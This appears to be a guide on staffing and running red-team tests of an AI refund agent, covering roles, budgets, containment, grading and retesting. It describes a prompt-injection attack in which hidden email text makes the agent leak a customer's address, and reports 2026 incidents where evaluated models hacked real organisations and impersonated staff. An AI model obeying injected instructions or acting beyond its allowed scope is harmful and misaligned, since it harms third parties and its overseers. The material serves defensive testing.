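The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out in some detail who should take part in a test. Version 1.10, from March 2025, was still the latest the institute listed in August 2026. The guide advises companies that develop or provide AI systems and creates no legal duties, even where it uses the word "must". It uses that word for only a few points about the team. A red team must have a leader, and whoever plans and carries out the attacks must be independent of the manager responsible for the system.

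The institute's other advice is more flexible. The attack planner should know AI attacks and defences, and may need to work with conventional security red teamers. Data scientists and experts in the system's field should also take part. If the risks are high, the institute recommends outside experts, such as doctors, nurses and medical lawyers for a healthcare system. It also wants senior management to oversee the test, and people who manage risk for the whole organisation to join when necessary.

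The field experts contribute mainly when the team works out what could go wrong and when it prepares the final report. A fraud specialist could do both for the refund agent in a few days, so this is affordable. It also fits the weak evidence that people from another profession may help more with judging findings than with producing them. But if the fraud specialist sees only the findings in the final report, a tester may already have discarded an important one as harmless.

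The institute's rules require the attack planner to be independent of the system's manager, but they also make that manager responsible for allocating the budget and assigning the people. A product manager who is behind schedule could follow the rules and still approve only three days of testing. The retailer should have someone else set the budget, such as the executive who will read the report.

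When a company doesn't have enough suitable staff, the institute advises it to use a third party. The contract should cover confidential information and security measures, forbid subcontracting and, if necessary, allow audits. The institute based the guide on studies and precedents from Japan and abroad, but its advice on roles doesn't cite any comparison of differently staffed teams. Companies can use the advice as a checklist of people to consider, but it isn't evidence that a team with all of them finds more problems.

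### One person with two skills or two specialists

Whatever structure the retailer chooses, it may have to decide between hiring people who know two fields and pairing specialists. The detection formula gives a rough idea of how good the people who know two fields need to be. With the same probabilities as before (0.5 in a specialist's own field and 0.1 outside it), a security tester and an ML researcher together find 55% of the security and model flaws. Two people who know both fields would find the same share if each had a probability of about 0.33 in both, a third lower than a specialist's in their own field.

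People with both skills are more likely than specialists to find a chained flaw with one security step and one model step only if the testers don't talk to one another. With good communication, either team finds both steps about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). Without it, the two specialists find both about 10% of the time, and the people with both skills about 20%.

The retailer can also teach each specialist the basics of the other's field. If this raises each specialist's chance of finding a flaw outside their own field from 0.1 to 0.3, the pair finds 65% of the flaws of each kind. They find the chained flaw 42% of the time if they communicate and 28% of the time if they don't. In this example, the cross-trained pair does better than either of the other teams. Anthropic did something similar when it taught biosecurity experts to jailbreak a model, although it hasn't shown how much the lessons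 improved their results.

| Team of two | Each single flaw | Chained flaw, if they talk | Chained flaw, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists (0.5 and 0.1) | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| Two people with both skills (0.33 in each) | 55% | 30% | 20% |
| Two specialists with extra training (0.5 and 0.3) | 65% | 42% | 28% |

The numbers are invented and leave out the cost of training, which favours the pair with extra training. They are also based on the assumption that people with two skills are weaker in each field than a specialist. This may not be true, because Nielsen's double specialists found more problems than his usability specialists did.

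People with two skills can be hard to replace, because the retailer loses both when one person leaves. They also can't provide a second opinion on their own judgements. A hacker who has learned some ethics might decide that a curt reply to a bereaved customer is acceptable, and nobody would question it.

It seems sensible to look for people who combine offensive security and ML research, the two fields whose work overlaps most. Both involve writing programs that attack a system, and prompt injection requires some of each. Responsible AI overlaps less with either, so the retailer would usually do better to pair a responsible-AI specialist with a technical tester. Candidates should demonstrate each claimed skill on a practice system, since it is easy to list skills on a CV.

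### Starting without an AI red team

Suppose a smaller retailer buys the same refund agent but has only one security engineer and no specialist in responsible AI or machine learning. Bryan told CSO Online that every organisation that deploys AI needs to understand its risks, even though not all will have a specialised AI red team. This retailer could start with a small core team, borrow staff who know its customers, and hire the two missing specialists by the day.

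The table shows a possible budget for a year with two full tests, assuming an employee costs $1,000 a day and a contractor costs $2,000.

| Person | Days a year | Cost | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer, one day a week | 45 | $45,000 | Leads the tests and keeps the tools and records |
| Customer-service supervisor | 6 | $6,000 | Supplies real questions and judges replies |
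| Fraud analyst | 6 | $6,000 | Suggests scams and judges losses |
| ML researcher, on contract | 10 | $20,000 | Builds attack scripts and designs repeated runs |
| Responsible-AI specialist, on contract | 8 | $16,000 | Plans and judges tests of harm and unfairness |

The total is $93,000, but $57,000 of that is time the retailer already pays for. The remaining $36,000 is new spending, only $11,000 more than Forrester's figure of $25,000 for basic automated testing. The security engineer has to be able to run the researcher's scripts alone, or the retailer will have to pay the researcher again after every change. If this is still too expensive, the retailer could save more by limiting the agent to drafting refunds for an employee to approve, which would reduce the testing it needs.

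The engineer should report to whoever is responsible for security or risk, never to the manager who is launching the agent. In a very small company, the engineer may have to report to the owner.

### A decision table

The kind of system being tested matters most, because it determines which skills the test requires. How often the company releases systems determines how quickly specialists must be available, and its existing staff determine which specialists it has to hire.

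| System | Full tests needed | Existing staff | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal assistant that can't act and holds little private data | One or two a year | Security team | Small core in security, with a responsible-AI colleague for a day or two |
| Public chatbot that only answers questions | A few a year | Responsible-AI team | Small core in responsible AI, borrowing a penetration tester and a statistician |
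| Agent that reads strangers' messages and can spend money or open records | A few a year | Security team and one or two other specialists | Small core in security, with borrowed staff and outsiders for missing skills |
| Several such agents | More than about 20 a year | At least two of the three professions | Permanent mixed team |
| Several such agents | More than about 20 a year | Established teams in different departments | Joint operations with a permanent lead |
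| System that could injure many people | Before every major release | Any | Permanent team or joint operations, plus outside testers |
| Any system that can cause serious loss | One or two a year | Nobody suitable | Outside testers, with one employee who owns the fixes |

The threshold of about 20 tests a year is based on invented figures for borrowing specialists, so a company would need to recalculate it with its own. If borrowing takes 40 days per test rather than 20, a permanent team takes fewer days overall at 11 tests a year.

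To use the table for the refund agent, assume that the original retailer has four penetration testers, one responsible-AI specialist and no ML researcher. It changes the agent's instructions every month, and the vendor replaces the model twice a year. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists changes to a system's standing instructions as a reason to retest, but a full test every month would be excessive. The retailer could rerun its scripts after each monthly change and reserve full tests for the launch, new models and new tools, or about four full tests a year.

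The agent reads strangers' email and spends money, so the third row applies. One of the penetration testers should become the core lead and spend a day or two a week on the agent between tests. The responsible-AI specialist, a fraud analyst and a customer-service supervisor should join each full test, and an ML researcher should come in on contract. The lead should report to an executive outside the product team, who also sets the budget. For the first launch, the retailer might pay an outside tester for a few days to attack whatever its own staff believe they have secured.

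This arrangement would stop making sense if the retailer started using agents throughout the business. Six agents, each fully tested four times a year, would require 24 tests, and borrowing specialists would cost more than employing permanent ones. The specialists' own departments would probably object to lending them long before then.

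## Running a test with a mixed team

A penetration tester leads the retailer's pre-launch test, working with a responsible-AI specialist and an ML researcher on contract. A fraud analyst and a customer-service supervisor can each spare about 12 hours. The plan below gives the team two weeks with a copy of the refund agent. The hours are invented, and testing an agent with more tools would take more.

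| Day | Work | Offensive security | ML research | Responsible AI | Fraud and customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scope and shared threat model | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | Rules of engagement, containment checks | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 to midday on 5 | Individual exploration | 20 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| Afternoon of 5 | Exchange of partial findings | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6–7 | Joint work on chained flaws | 16 | 14 | 10 | 2 |
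| 8 | Grading | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | Report | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | Retest of the first fixes | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| | Total hours | 76 | 62 | 56 | 24 |

Developers shouldn't have to wait for the report. If a tester finds on day 3 that the log store is open to the internet, the lead should phone its owner the same day.

### Scope and threat model

On the first morning, the team and the agent's owner agree on what to test. The test copy of the agent should have the same instructions, tools and refund limits as the version the retailer plans to launch. The vendor's servers are out of scope unless the vendor has given written permission.

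The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting threat modelling with the most severe outcomes, then listing the tools, skills and resources an attacker would need. Sinha and colleagues would also put a business value on each asset. Everyone on the team should write down their own worst outcomes before hearing anyone else's, or the team will probably adopt the lead's list. The fraud analyst might write that a ring of fake accounts collects refunds all weekend, and the responsible-AI specialist that a customer sends a swollen battery by post and it catches fire in a van. The battery scenario involves no attacker, so the threat model also needs a few lines on ordinary customers, including what they want and what state they may be in when they write.

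The team also has to settle what counts as a finding, because each profession has its own standard. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise agreeing on this before testing starts, because two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything is wrong. They work for Scale AI, which sells such testing. For the refund agent, a workable rule is that a finding must state who loses what, the exact steps or emails, how many times the team ran them, and how many runs failed. Anything that falls short goes on a list of partial findings, and nobody may delete it.

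### Rules of engagement

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists what security teams usually put in the scope of a penetration test: targets, excluded systems, credentials, stopping conditions, a duty to report any contact with production data, and how long to keep the evidence. For the refund agent, the rules might require testers to use 30 invented customer accounts, never email a real customer, and stop the test if a message leaves the test network. The rules should also name one person who can halt the test at any hour, and a deputy.

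The same commentary warns that a scope can be correct while the environment is wrong. Several AI developers and evaluators learned this in 2026.

### When tests reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The models were working on hacking exercises in environments from an outside evaluator, Irregular. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. Anthropic later counted four such incidents.

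Meta had a similar case in August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that one of its models exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service after a misconfiguration by Irregular, the evaluator, gave the model internet access. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Meta's case probably isn't independent evidence, because Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its customers' later disclosures all concern the issue that one of them first reported on 30 July.

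The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem, because it had deliberately given its models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a volunteer who maintained a software project refused an agent's malicious code. This test also had a misconfiguration, this time in the task instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise by the intended route.

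None of the accounts gives a lack of people who understood infrastructure as a cause. Someone who runs servers for a living would probably have thought to check every route to the internet beforehand, which Anthropic says would have helped. But Irregular's whole business is security evaluation, and AISI's own security team noticed the strange traffic. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In separate work, AISI included a security researcher when red teaming its own research platform.

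A later AISI test shows that skilled people make such mistakes too. AISI built a simulated company network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture. A misconfigured router still let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

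The causes the organisations do name are more ordinary. Anthropic and its partner had different ideas of how the environment worked. Irregular describes typical turnarounds of 48 to 72 hours, and blames "human oversight" for a fictional company name that matched a real web domain. AISI hadn't reconsidered open internet access as models improved, and wasn't monitoring the runs live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, and that its models' recklessness and motivated reasoning contributed.

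Missing infrastructure skill is therefore a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it was one. These are the organisations' own accounts, and a company is unlikely to announce that its staff lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic and AISI both planned outside reviews by METR, an independent evaluator, which may reveal more. In the meantime, the retailer shouldn't assume that having a penetration tester on the team makes the test safe, because somebody still has to be responsible for the check and have time to do it.

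The problem continued after the summer. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff.

### Containing the refund agent

The team needs to contain two programs during this test. The refund agent can send email and pay money, and the ML researcher's attack program may itself be an agent. After the incidents, Anthropic asked its outside evaluators to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's interface, and verify this before every evaluation. It also wants a monitor that follows each run and stops the run if the model leaves the agreed scope.

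The penetration tester can do the basic check on day 2 by trying to reach an outside website, send an email and make a payment from inside the test environment. All three attempts should fail. The ML researcher should then repeat them without seeing the tester's notes, and a script should run them again each morning in case somebody changed a setting overnight.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how to keep such a test realistic by running a browser agent in a sealed copy of the web. The agent visits ordinary web addresses, but a local program intercepts each request and returns an invented page. Each run starts from the same clean state. The retailer could do the same with email, so that the agent appears to write to a customer's normal address but the message goes to a test mailbox. Even if an invented address belonged to a real person, that person would receive nothing.

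Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent whose target is offline may look for another target. It asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

Sealing the environment also improves the measurements. NIST calls internet access a common cause of "solution contamination", in which an agent finds an answer that wouldn't be available in the situation under study.

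If the retailer hires outside testers, it should ask them to record the configuration of every run. SC Media's commentary points out that an evaluator may discover months later that its set-up was faulty. Without those records, the evaluator can't tell the customer which results to throw away.

### Exploration and exchange

For two and a half days, everyone works alone. The penetration tester tests the order search, the hosting and the payment limits. The ML researcher builds the adaptive search and repeats ordinary requests. The responsible-AI specialist writes to the agent as a grieving, confused or angry customer, using real questions from the supervisor. They don't discuss their results yet, so that one person's early discovery doesn't lead everyone to test the same thing.

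Pooling partial findings can more than triple a mixed team's chance of finding a chained flaw, as calculated earlier, so the team shouldn't leave the exchange to chance conversations. On day 5, each person brings a card for each of their partial findings, with what the weakness gives an attacker written on one side and what an attacker needs in order to use it on the other. The team then looks for pairs in which one weakness gives an attacker what they need to use the other. Twelve cards make 66 pairs, which take a little over two hours to check at two minutes each. The team spends the rest of the afternoon choosing which pairs to test.

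Suppose the penetration tester has written on a card that the order search returns any customer's current address, but that an attacker needs a way to use the search. The ML researcher has written that hidden text in an email can make the agent look up any order number in the email. Over the next two days, they write an email that asks about a late parcel and contains hidden instructions to look up another customer's order and include the address in the reply. The agent usually looks up the order but reveals the address in only 3 of 100 runs.

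### Reporting a failure seen in 3 of 100 runs

The team would mislead the owner by dismissing this result, as the penetration tester may want to do, or by reporting only "3%", as the ML researcher may prefer.

The team should report the number of successes, the number of runs, a 95% confidence interval and the exact set-up. For 3 successes in 100 independent runs, the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives an interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 0.6%, the team would have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more successes, and at 8.5% it would have about the same chance of seeing three or fewer.

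The report should then express the rate as a risk the owner cares about. At 3%, a person who sends the email 50 times has a 78% chance of getting the address at least once. Across the interval, this chance ranges from roughly one in four to near certainty. The entry might read: "The agent disclosed another customer's address in 3 of 100 runs (95% interval 0.6% to 8.5%). An attacker who can send 50 emails will probably succeed."

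The interval only accounts for random variation between runs of this particular email, not for better wordings an attacker might find. It can also mislead if the researcher tried 40 versions on 100 runs each and reported the best one, because that version may have been lucky. The researcher should pick the version first and then measure it on new runs.

### One finding on two scales

On day 8, the penetration tester grades the leak on a security scale and the responsible-AI specialist grades it on a harm scale, both from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). They work separately and write down their reasons. Both scales are invented for this example.

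| Question | Security scale | Harm scale |
|---|---|---|
| What does it take? | An email account and an order number | An order number from an old packing slip |
| How often does it work? | 3 of 100 runs | Often enough for someone who keeps trying |
| What is the loss? | One name and address per success | A violent former partner finds a customer who has moved |
| Can the retailer undo it? | It can restrict the search | Not for the customer |
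| Grade | 2 (medium) | 4 (critical) |

Averaging the two grades would give 3, which neither of them believes, so it would be better to find out which facts they disagree about. The tester was thinking of a criminal who wants thousands of addresses and would find this method slow, while the specialist was thinking of someone who wants one address and has plenty of time. The team can test the specialist's case by checking whether packing slips show the order number and whether the search returns the customer's current address rather than the old one. If both are true, the grade is 4 and the retailer fixes the flaw before launch. If the search returns only the old address, the specialist should lower the grade.

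When the two graders disagree, the higher grade stands until the person who gave it changes it or the facts behind it turn out to be wrong. The graders must check those facts, because almost any flaw could hurt somebody in an unlikely enough scenario, and without checks every finding would end up graded critical. The report should show both original grades and the reason for the final one. If the graders can't agree on the facts by the end of the day, the executive who receives the report decides.

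The security scale cannot be applied to a harm with no attacker, because there is no attacker's effort to estimate. The team should instead estimate how often ordinary customers will end up in the situation. Suppose 40 customers a month ask about a swollen battery and the agent tells one in ten to post it back, which puts about four dangerous parcels a month in the mail. The supervisor can supply the number of questions, and someone from product safety can say what such a battery may do in transit. The penetration tester may challenge those figures but may not lower the grade on the grounds that there was no attacker.

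### Who should judge an output

In November 2026, Oathout and colleagues explained why graders of cyber-misuse tests need to know the subject. Scale tests whether a model would help someone attack computers. Its graders score the user's request in each conversation before they read the model's reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent question look malicious and a harmless one makes a malicious question look innocent. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply.

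The two scores together determine the severity. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. The graders also score the conversation as a whole, because three partial answers may add up to a working tool.

Most people couldn't answer the second question. They can see that a model has written 200 lines of code, but they can't tell whether the code would run or whether the hard part is missing. This is why Scale wants cybersecurity experts to judge what a coding agent has built.

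This is a good argument, but Scale has a commercial reason to make it. The main figures in its account also come from replies judged by a language model rather than by experts. Scale gave 1,849 prompts to six models, and the judging model marked violations on 44% of prompts for the worst model, which was open-weight, and on under 1% for the two best. In another Scale project, a set of 600 chemistry questions, models and experts differed significantly in how dangerous they rated the questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

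Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes an early OpenAI run in which AI agents claimed 200 successful attacks on Linux. Human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one assigned. Those 20 attacks worked, so a program that only checked for success would have passed all 200. OpenAI didn't test whether less expert reviewers would also have caught the errors.

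For the refund agent, a language model can sort thousands of replies, and the fraud analyst and the supervisor can then read a sample of perhaps 100. The sample should include replies that the model considered harmless. They can also follow Scale's order of work, reading the customer's email and writing down a fair answer before looking at what the agent did. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. The retailer should too, or it will reward an agent that saves the retailer money by turning down honest customers.

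### Report and retest

Every finding in the report needs a named owner, a deadline and a retest date. A finding assigned only to "engineering" will probably still be unfixed at launch. The barriers that interviewees described to Ren and colleagues are easier to overcome if the executive has agreed in advance which grades of finding will delay a launch.

The leak has two parts that need different retests. The developers can restrict the order search to the sender's own orders. Because the search is ordinary software, the penetration tester can query it directly with someone else's order number, also try a forged sender address, and be fairly sure after a few attempts whether the restriction works.

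If the developers instead add a filter or change the model's instructions, a few failed attempts are little evidence that the fix works. Help Net Security's *Cycode pairs AI pentesting with automated fixes for app and API flaws* (2026) describes a product that closes a finding when the original attack fails twice in a row. This may be reasonable for the app flaws it looks for. For an email that works in 3% of runs, the team would need 99 runs without a success to keep the chance of passing a useless fix below 5%. If the true rate was at the bottom of the interval, it would need about 500 runs, which would cost $25 at five cents each.

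Restricting the search stops this leak, but the agent still follows instructions in strangers' emails, and no patch exists for that. The penetration tester may want to close the ticket because the attack no longer works, while the ML researcher may see no point in reporting a weakness that everybody knows is unfixable. The team should close the finding for this specific leak but keep the general weakness open, along with the recommended limits on what the agent can do. An executive should accept the remaining risk in writing, with an expiry date. The acceptance should also lapse as soon as the agent gets a new tool, because the same weakness may then do much more harm.

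### Care for testers

Testers may spend days writing as someone who is suicidal or bereaved, reading abuse, or looking at photographs of injuries. Sinha and colleagues compare the risks of this work to those that content moderators face.

To limit exposure, the retailer can ask people beforehand which material they are willing to handle and let them change their minds without giving a reason. This has to be a real choice, unlike in a case Ren and colleagues heard about, where managers shifted such work to women. A program can sort replies first, so that people read only a sample, and images can stay blurred until a grader needs the detail. The lead could limit such work to two hours a day and never schedule it last. The retailer should pay for confidential counselling and offer it to contractors too, who may otherwise have none.

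The plan should also cover people who didn't expect to see disturbing material. A fraud analyst who joins to help with grading may open a transcript about self-harm without warning, so each file needs a short label of its contents.

### Signs that the team is failing

The lead should look for these signs at the exchange on day 5, when there is still a week to make changes, and again in the draft report stage. The signs are practical judgements, and any one of them can have an innocent explanation.

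- **The professions work in parallel and never exchange anything.** No finding has two people's names on it, and the draft has a separate chapter for each profession. A simple system may have no chained flaws, but the list should at least show which pairs the team tried.
- **One profession sets all the severities.** The final grades always match the penetration tester's, or the harm column is empty. The lead should pick three findings and ask the other graders what they would have given before they saw the tester's grade.
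- **Findings have no owner.** The report names departments instead of people, or the retest dates are blank. The lead should take these to the executive before the report goes out, since the team will have dispersed a week later.
- **Specialists arrive only to sign off.** The responsible-AI specialist's first recorded hours are on day 8, and nothing in the threat model came from them. They can then correct a grade, but it is too late for them to ask the agent about a battery.
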